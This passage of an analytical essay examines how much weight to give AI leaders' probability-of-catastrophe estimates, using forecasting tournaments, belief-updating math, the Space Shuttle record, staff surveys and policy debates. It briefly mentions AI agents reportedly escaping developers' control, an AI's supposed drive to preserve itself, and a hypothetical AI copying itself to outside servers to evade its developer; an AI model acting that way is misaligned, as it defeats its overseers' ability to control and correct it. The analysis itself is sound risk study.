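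The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because they expected all technology to advance quickly, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Either explanation could also apply to an AI leader who has been right about fast progress.

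Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat the very simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Extending trends would never predict an unprecedented event, so doing well on these questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating the probability of extinction.

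The institute then compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whether to believe someone who says 0.38% or someone who says 10%.

One reason may be that the participants most and least concerned about AI made similar short-run forecasts. According to a passage from the tournament's report, quoted in the comments on the announcement, they showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecasts for 2024, events in 2024 can't show which of them is right about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began, writing that the field has "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies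 for long-run outcomes".

The correlation might also be hard to detect because there were only thirty-eight questions, few of them about AI, and the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by just 0.18 standard deviations. The next large batch of questions, due to resolve in 2030, will be a better test because the groups disagree more about them. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%.

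Forecasters who did well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The superforecasters' higher scores came from being better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked to for years, so the scores may reflect familiarity rather than insight. A commenter also pointed out that some groups with outstanding records elsewhere, such as the forecasting team Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

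After the tournament, the organizers asked participants for their estimates on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Timing matters, but even on that assumption the superforecasters stayed far below the figures Hubinger and Amodei give. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous powerful AI would be, and the leaders' record of forecasting AI progress doesn't show whether they are right about that.

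### How much should an estimate move?

Another test doesn't require knowing whether a forecast was right. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that as evidence arrives, the expected movement in a rational person's belief equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person knows the answer.

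A belief of 25% has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the squared changes in the belief should add up to 0.1875 on average by the time the truth is known. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and wonders whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
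| heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average of the four is 0.1875. If the person saw both coins at once, the belief would jump to 100% a quarter of the time, for a movement of 0.5625, and fall to 0% the rest of the time, for a movement of 0.0625, which also averages 0.1875. The expected total doesn't depend on how the evidence arrives, because a rational person can't predict which way their own belief will move next.

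Someone whose estimates move much more than this is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Christiano has warned that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, which would be a more extreme case. Each swing from 33% to 66% adds about 0.11, the square of the change, so three swings would exceed the 0.25 total movement expected from a belief that starts at 50%.

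Amodei's public figures show the opposite pattern. The next table uses the midpoint where he gave a range or two numbers. He gave the 2025 figure on stage to Axios. The 2026 figure comes from a published summary of his interview with Chang, according to which he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of civilizational collapse.

| Date | Stated figure | Midpoint | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 10% or 20% | 15% | |
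| October 2023 | 10–25% | 17.5% | 0.0006 |
| September 2025 | 25% | 25% | 0.0056 |
| June 2026 | 10–25% | 17.5% | 0.0056 |

The total is about 0.012, a small fraction of 0.1875, but rounding makes even this figure doubtful. If he was thinking in quarters when he said 25%, a steady belief of 20% fits all four statements, and the total movement would be zero. If his belief instead went from 20% to 10%, up to 25% and back to 10%, the total would be 0.055. Augenblick and Rabin find that small amounts of rounding have little effect on their test but that very large errors can make people's beliefs seem to move too much. The event he was describing may also have changed from one interview to the next.

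The test doesn't show that Amodei's estimate is stuck. AI went from writing passable essays to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in those three years, which might be expected to change an estimate that tracks the danger. But the 0.1875 is an average over the whole period until the truth is known, which may be decades from now. Also, only surprises should change a rational belief. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic's rise didn't surprise him because it followed "a smooth line on the graph", and if he foresaw AI's progress equally well, that progress gave him no reason to change his estimate. Good and bad news may also have cancelled out.

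Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series of estimates can move too little to be rational. Their example is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a blunder. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, and if he never makes one, the total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is close to zero. A risk of AI catastrophe could behave the same way. Suppose someone's estimate starts at 25% and falls by half a percentage point in each of 50 safe years, reaching zero. The total movement is 0.00125. Nearly all of the expected movement comes from futures in which the catastrophe happens and the estimate jumps to 100%.

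We would learn more from many leaders' estimates of many events, recorded at regular intervals. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for datasets with a total movement of at least 3, about 250 times the movement in Amodei's estimates. So far, his public statements have changed more than his estimate has. In September 2026 he told CBS News (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026) that the pace of AI was a warning sign and that "we need to slow down". He may have become more worried without publishing a new estimate, or he may have held the same belief all along and decided it was time to act on it.

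### Managers, engineers and the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people inside an organization gave very different probabilities of disaster and events later showed who was closer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In his *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

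NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one in every 68 flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses was about 24%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million. The likelihood ratio is about 260,000, or 18 bits, in favor of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because Feynman wrote after the first loss. If we count only the 110 flights after Challenger, one of which ended in disaster, the ratio is still about 330, or more than eight bits. NASA had also redesigned parts of the shuttle before those flights, which should have favored the managers' estimate.

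Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The engineers' figure gave such a run a 79% chance, and the managers' figure gave it almost 100%. The successes therefore favored the managers' figure by only 0.35 bits, though they might have seemed very reassuring to someone watching the launches. AI companies have also released many models without a catastrophe, but that record can't distinguish a small risk from a tiny one either, and it is even weaker evidence about models that don't exist yet.

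People sometimes cite the case as a reason to trust staff over executives. Managers who had to defend a program to Congress and the public gave a figure a thousand times lower than the people who worked on the engines did. There is no such gap in the public estimates from Anthropic, though, since Amodei's 25% is compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%".

The engineers also had a record of failures in similar machines to start from, which is why their estimates were close. Nobody in AI has such a record. Feynman described a range safety officer who had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Better parts and more careful inspection made a figure near 1 in 100 a reasonable guess for the shuttle.

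## How far should a forecaster move on hearing one?

A forecaster who hears an AI leader say "25%" can work out how far to move her own estimate if she guesses how likely the leader would have been to say the same thing in a safer world. She has to guess because she can't look up how often such statements come true, whereas shuttle engineers could start from thousands of earlier rocket flights.

Suppose she thinks the world is one of two kinds. In a "hard" world, powerful AI is difficult to control and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. In an "easy" world the chance is 2%. She gives hard worlds a probability of 20%, so her overall estimate is

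0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2% = 9.6%

She thinks the leader would say "25%" in 60% of hard worlds and 40% of easy ones, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.5. Her odds of a hard world rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%, and her estimate of the risk rises to 12.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for other likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio of "25%" | Probability of a hard world | Risk of catastrophe |
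|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.6% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 33% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 21.0% |
| 6 | 60% | 24.8% |

The leader's 25% should affect the forecaster's estimate only through how much more likely he is to say it in the hard worlds than in the others. He would have to be about six times more likely for her to reach 25% herself. No statement could take her above 40%, because that is the probability she gives catastrophe even in the hard worlds.

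If hearing "25%" would raise the forecaster's estimate, hearing any other answer has to lower it. With these numbers, she sees a 44% chance of hearing "25%", which would raise her estimate to 12.4%, and a 56% chance of hearing something else, which would lower it to 7.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two average to her original 9.6%. A forecaster who becomes more worried after every interview, whatever the leader says, is therefore making a mistake.

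### What raises or lowers the ratio?

The ratio depends on how well the leader's belief tracks the danger and how well his words track his belief. Suppose he would be very worried in 60% of hard worlds and 20% of easy ones. If the forecaster could read his mind, finding him worried would have a ratio of 3. But she hears only his public statements, so she also has to allow for his motives. The table below uses the same invented percentages as the earlier example about statements against interest.

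| What the forecaster knows | Likelihood ratio | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| the leader is privately very worried | 3 | 18.3% |
| he sounds alarmed and gains from sounding calm | 2.2 | 15.4% |
| he sounds alarmed and could gain either way | 1.4 | 11.6% |
| he sounds alarmed and gains from it | 1.2 | 10.8% |

Settling whether warnings are a sales pitch would therefore move this forecaster's estimate by less than five percentage points. Even proof that the leader is sincere couldn't raise it above 18.3%. And if he would be very worried in 50% of easy worlds instead of 20%, knowing exactly what he believes would have a ratio of only 1.2. Sincerity matters, but it can't make up for a belief that has little to do with the danger.

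Vague wording also lowers the ratio. A forecaster who wants the probability of extinction learns less from Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" than from a statement about extinction, because Amodei might use that phrase even if the worst likely outcome were a dictatorship. The ratio is higher for a leader who names the event and the deadline, and whose figure changes when the interviewer changes the conditions.

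Rounding an estimate loses less information than repeating it out of habit. If a leader would believe about 30% in a hard world and about 3% in an easy one, the two answers are still far apart after rounding to the nearest 5%. But a leader who says "10 to 25%" because he has always said it would say it in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The leaders' record of expecting fast progress is a reason to trust them more on when powerful AI will arrive. It hardly raises the ratio, because hard and easy worlds differ in how dangerous that AI will be.

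The forecaster also has to ask whether she is hearing anything new. Amodei has given figures between 10 and 25% since 2023. If she knew that when she settled on 20% for hard worlds, she has already used the information, and hearing it again on another podcast should not change her estimate.

### What could a leader know that outsiders don't?

The best reason for a high ratio is that leaders have private information. They use models months before the public does, see the results of internal safety tests, and hear about failures that never reach the press. They also know things about their own companies that no test could measure, such as whether they would delay a profitable model.

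A percentage is a poor way to share evidence. If a leader raises his estimate from 15% to 25% after a frightening test, listeners can't tell whether he saw something new, rounded differently or just felt gloomier. If he publishes the test, they can judge it for themselves. Suppose a method for detecting deception would fail on the newest model in 60% of hard worlds and 10% of easy ones. News of the failure would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would move the forecaster to about 25%, even if nobody had stated a p(doom).

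Anthropic released a more useful kind of data in October 2026. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. This is relevant to catastrophe because many plans for controlling AI rely on people checking its work. More reassuringly, *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a summary of the same research, mentions that Anthropic's programmers undo or delete code written by agents about as often as code written by people. A forecaster can use both findings even if she disagrees with Amodei about what they mean.

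Another way to look for private information is to check whether insiders and outsiders agree about what AI can already do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly identical questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). The two groups had similar views of AI's current abilities but disagreed about the future. 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected 28%.

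Most of the gap seems to come from how the two groups extrapolate. If the staff's main advantage were secret knowledge of what AI can do, the gap should show up in their answers about the present. The staff may extrapolate better, since they have watched from the inside as several generations of models improved. But a forecaster can extrapolate for herself, so she has less reason to defer to them than if they had seen something she couldn't.

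The groups did differ on one question about the present. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. The two groups' answers also imply different economic growth for 2030, with a median of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings account for the largest part of that gap, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey. So the staff do have experience that most people lack. It could reflect better tools, or jobs that happen to suit AI.

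Some of the gap may also come from how Anthropic ran the two surveys. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those answers, which made up 12 to 21% of the total depending on the question. The staff could only skip a question. The public's expectations may also be changing. When the pollster repeated the survey in late September, after OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes solution, the share of adults expecting Nobel-level discoveries had risen from 39% to 44%.

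The survey covered capabilities and work, not catastrophe, and expecting rapid progress is different from expecting disaster. Staff and US workers who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. Yet knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people more afraid of it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the US public.

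### Counting the same opinion twice

The forecaster should multiply two leaders' ratios only if the leaders would have made their statements independently in each kind of world. If that holds, and a second leader also says "25%" with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is 2.25. That would put hard worlds at 36% and the overall risk at 15.7%.

Suppose the second leader repeats the first one's figure half the time and forms his own estimate the other half. If the first says "25%", the second will say the same in 80% of hard worlds and 70% of easy ones. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, and the forecaster should move only to 13.4%. If he always repeated the first leader's figure, his statement would add no information.

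AI leaders' estimates are far from independent, because the leaders read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers and have heard each other's figures for years.

Hinton's two figures from 2024, above 50% on his own judgment and 10 to 20% after allowing for other people's views, show how much double counting can matter. Suppose other experts say 5%, and the forecaster gives Hinton and the others equal weight, using the averaging method explained below. She gets 19% if she uses 50% for Hinton, but only 9% if she uses 15%, because Hinton has already lowered that figure to allow for others' views and her average counts them again.

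Few AI leaders say whether their estimate is their own reading of the evidence or has been adjusted for other people's views. Amodei's 25% could be his own reading, or he could have reached it after years of arguing with people who say 2% and people who say 90%. An interviewer could find out by asking what he would say if he had never heard anyone else's estimate.

The same caution applies to staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Amodei leads his workforce through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks. Employees who share his fears may be passing on his opinion. If all 1,334 people in Anthropic's survey had said AI was dangerous, and each statement was only 1.01 times as likely in a hard world, treating the statements as independent would give a combined ratio of over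 500,000. A forecaster should not update by that much, because statements influenced by the same boss are not independent.

### Who gets asked?

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nobody said less than 5%.

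This does little to confirm Amodei's 25%, partly because the question covered every cause, not only AI, but mainly because of how the group was selected. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organizers would have had little reason to invite them. Suppose half of all AI researchers would put the risk above 10% in a hard world, and a fifth would in an easy one. In a random sample of 59, we would expect about 30 to give such an answer in a hard world and about 12 in an easy one, so the answers would be informative. If only worried people attend, all 59 will give such an answer in either world, and the likelihood ratio will be 1, however large or distinguished the group.

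*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tries to find out why some experts worry about AI and others don't. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control and, if necessary, switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents also rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

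The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Overall, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Field takes this as a reason to explain such concepts better. If learning the arguments is what makes people worry, a forecaster should give more weight to the people who know them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. These researchers also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so neither group was better informed on both subjects.

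The survey at Harvard gives some idea of how hearing the arguments changes people's estimates. The audience heard a short talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion in which the moderator raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares wrote with the moderator, reports that the median answer of the 89 people who completed both questionnaires rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

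This is roughly what we would expect if people were updating sensibly, since the arguments were new to the beginners and familiar to the experts. We would also expect it if a persuasive speaker had swayed people who hadn't yet heard the best replies, and we can't tell from the questionnaires which happened. The paper's likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 is evidence that the event raised people's estimates. A forecaster who applied it to the danger itself would be making a serious mistake.

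Selection also affects the leaders' figures. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% would probably refuse to run a frontier lab, and someone who put it at one in a million would have had little reason to found one devoted to safety. An estimate of 10 to 25% makes the work seem both important and worth doing. If the job attracts people in that range, the heads of safety-minded labs would give similar figures whether catastrophe was hard or easy to avoid.

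### Averaging instead of updating

A forecaster who can't estimate a likelihood ratio has a simpler option, which is to average the leader's figure with her own. Suppose she believes 5%, the leader says 25%, and she gives him a fifth of the weight. A plain average would be 9%. Forecasters often average the logarithms of the odds instead. Odds of 1 to 19 (5%) have a natural logarithm of −2.944, and odds of 1 to 3 (25%) have one of −1.099:

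0.8 × (−2.944) + 0.2 × (−1.099) = −2.575

Converting back gives odds of about 1 to 13, or 7%.

The two methods differ most when one of the estimates is tiny. If the leader says 25% and another forecaster says one in a thousand, a plain average with equal weights is about 12.5%, and it is still about 12.5% if the other forecaster says one in a million. Averaging log-odds gives 1.8% in the first case and 0.06% in the second. But averaging log-odds gives extreme answers too much influence. The online table of p(doom) values lists the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, and giving his estimate any weight at all would make the log-odds average zero.

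Averaging and updating can move a forecaster in opposite directions. If she starts by giving hard worlds a probability of 80%, her overall risk is 32.4%. Averaging in a leader's 25%, with a fifth of the weight, lowers it to about 31%. But if the leader is 1.5 times as likely to say "25%" in a hard world, updating raises it to 34.6%, even though his figure is lower than hers, because she had thought he might say something more reassuring.

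The right method depends on why the two people disagree. Two forecasters might both start at 5% and each find a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who hears from both should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4.75 twice, which gives a probability of about 54%. Averaging the two forecasts would give 20% and ignore half of the evidence. If both forecasters had instead reached 20% by reading the same report, multiplying would count the report twice, and 20% would be about right.

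Disagreements about AI catastrophe seem to come more from differences in judgement than in evidence. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups read and argued for eight weeks, with the skeptics spending a median of 80 hours, and by the end each side could summarize the other's case well. The skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Much of the difference came from their starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived.

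If 80 hours of argument moved the skeptics' odds by a factor of only 1.2, either they were stubborn or they heard little that they didn't already know. A bare "25%" contains less information than those conversations did. Once a forecaster has made sure that she and the leader mean the same event, it is better to average such a figure with her own, giving it a modest weight, than to update on it as evidence. If she starts at 5% and gives Amodei a fifth of the weight, her odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of about 1.45, which is already generous if she has heard his number before. Updating suits a new fact, such as a failed safety test, when she can estimate how probable it would be if catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. If a leader announces the failed test and a higher p(doom) together, she should update only on the test, unless she thinks he knows something more.

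## What use can a policymaker make of them?

A policymaker who acts on Amodei's 25% may impose burdens on people who never accepted the number, and will have to explain why, whereas a forecaster who gives it too much weight can correct her estimate the next day. So far, officials have mostly quoted p(doom) figures to argue that AI deserves attention, and there is little sign that anyone has used them to choose between policies.

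### How officials have used the figures

In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, told colleagues that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25%. The speech, recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), makes the same mistake as some press reports, because Amodei's range covered catastrophes that many people would survive. The speaker thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its help, and Lord Hunt did the same three weeks later when he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). An unsigned *AI Safety Briefing* aimed at the US Congress also opens with Amodei's range. Some legislators are evidently getting their information from campaigners, who have reason to pick the most striking numbers.

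Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator who wants to restrain AI, has described the risk in words more often than in percentages. In a February speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), he said that experts including Hinton saw "a real chance" of people losing control to AI. In March he drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), whose findings include Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. The findings also quote Amodei on jobs and on the power that AI will give humanity, but leave out his estimate of 25%.

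Sanders later made more drastic demands without giving a probability. In an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) held the companies to their written promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, bases its case on incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. He unveiled the bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

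Sanders treats the leaders' statements as admissions more than as forecasts. Common Dreams quotes him saying that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". An admission can justify asking a company what it is doing about a danger, even if nobody knows whether the company's estimate is accurate.

Politicians and officials reacted very differently to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. Senator Mark Kelly said that Washington needed to wake up, while President Trump said he had no such concerns, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), a senior Democrat said of Coxon that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The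 British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of a much milder danger than Hubinger had. Questioned in the House of Commons, he acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Legislators have occasionally asked whether the numbers are right. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary, *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), a researcher told senators that 10 to 20% was no exaggeration and that the risk could be much higher without regulation. This testimony gave the senators a second opinion but no way to check either one.

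### The case for ignoring the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not rely on such estimates at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a restriction depends on a probability, the government must be able to explain where the probability came from.
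2. There are only three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability. A forecaster can show how often similar events have happened, derive the number from a theory that both sides trust, or point to a record of good forecasts.
3. Nothing similar enough has happened. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these tells us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
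4. No theory fills the gap. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
5. A good record on other questions doesn't show that someone can estimate the risk of a rare disaster.
6. Governments therefore can't justify costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing models openly, by citing p(doom).

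Narayanan and Kapoor support the fifth step with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they assess, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

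The number is so large partly because the thought experiment gives the two forecasters different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough. No one will answer that many, but AI leaders' estimates are far above 1%, and about 130 shared questions would expose a forecaster who never went below 25%. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that anyone can tell 1% from one in a million, but a weaker reason to doubt that we could catch someone who habitually says 25%. Forecasts on other subjects, however many, would still not reveal a leader who exaggerated only the danger of AI.

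Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Much of their conclusion depends on this judgement, which is about politics rather than probability.

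Critics made the argument more bluntly after Hubinger's post. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt. In 1662 he used parish records to show that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before age six, and anyone with the same records could check his sums. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when a head of alignment science says "10%", the public takes it as an expert's estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. He wants AI staff to warn people without giving a number.

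The critics are right that p(doom) is not a statistic, and an official who presents it as one misleads people. But dropping the number, as Gold proposes, would make warnings harder to interpret. President Kennedy misunderstood "a fair chance" because it had no number, and Altman's "very low" has the same problem. A hunch can also be useful evidence of what the speaker believes, even if it is poor evidence about the danger.

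### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide whether to act. If it rejects a cheap precaution that would be worthwhile at any risk above 1%, it is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official writes down a number. It might have other reasons for refusing, such as respect for people's freedom, but then it should give those reasons instead of saying the probability is unknown.

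In a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject such restrictions, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would increase it. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Englander replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

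People have also made useful probability judgements without frequency data in other fields. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that they were well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained forecasters do well in geopolitics. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had ever left, but forecasters could compare an exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

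These successes show that a probability can be informative without a record of past cases. But the analysts and forecasters answered many questions, most of which were resolved within months or a few years, so they could learn from their mistakes and others could measure their skill. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophe, and in the tournament on threats to humanity, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's long-run estimates. Some steps on the way to a catastrophe are more like geopolitical questions, in that forecasters could make predictions about them and someone could score the results. One example is whether, before 2029, an AI system will copy itself to outside servers and evade its developer for a month.

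### One number for many possible responses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to p(doom) for almost the opposite reason. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, they call a single probability "defeatist" and would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. Someone might give a high number because they think people can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that listeners will assume the first when most experts mean the second, give up, and make the prediction come true.

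Two leaders can give the same estimate but disagree about whether regulation would help. Suppose one thinks the risk is 25% whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 45% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate well, and that they are equally likely to do either. Both leaders will say "25%", but the first thinks regulation would be useless, while the second thinks good regulation would cut the risk by 40 percentage points. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

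Yudkowsky and Soares don't think officials should wait for better estimates. They write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Whether they are right also depends on how much a shutdown would lower the risk and what people would lose by it.

### When does the size of the number matter?

A researcher commenting on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested starting with the decision. People in policy discussions care about p(doom) mainly because a higher risk would make them accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. An official can therefore work out at what probability the decision would change, then ask whether the evidence puts the risk above or below that level.

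Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 units by a tenth. If the risk is p, the measure saves 0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p units on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 1%. In general:

threshold = cost / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

The next table applies this to four estimates and adds two costlier measures that would reduce the risk by the same amount. For the tournament's participants, it uses median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100.

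| Estimate of the risk | Average saving | Worth 1 unit? | Worth 15 units? | Worth 50 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.38 | no | no | no |
| 3% (AI experts) | 3 | yes | no | no |
| 10% (a lower leader's figure) | 10 | yes | no | no |
| 25% (a higher leader's figure) | 25 | yes | yes | no |

The decision on the cheap measure depends on whether the leaders or the superforecasters are nearer the truth, not on whether a leader means 10% or 25%. That difference does determine whether the measure that costs 15 units is worth taking, and rounding or loose wording could easily change the result. An interview is too weak a basis for a decision that expensive. Even Amodei's highest figure doesn't justify a measure that costs 50 units.

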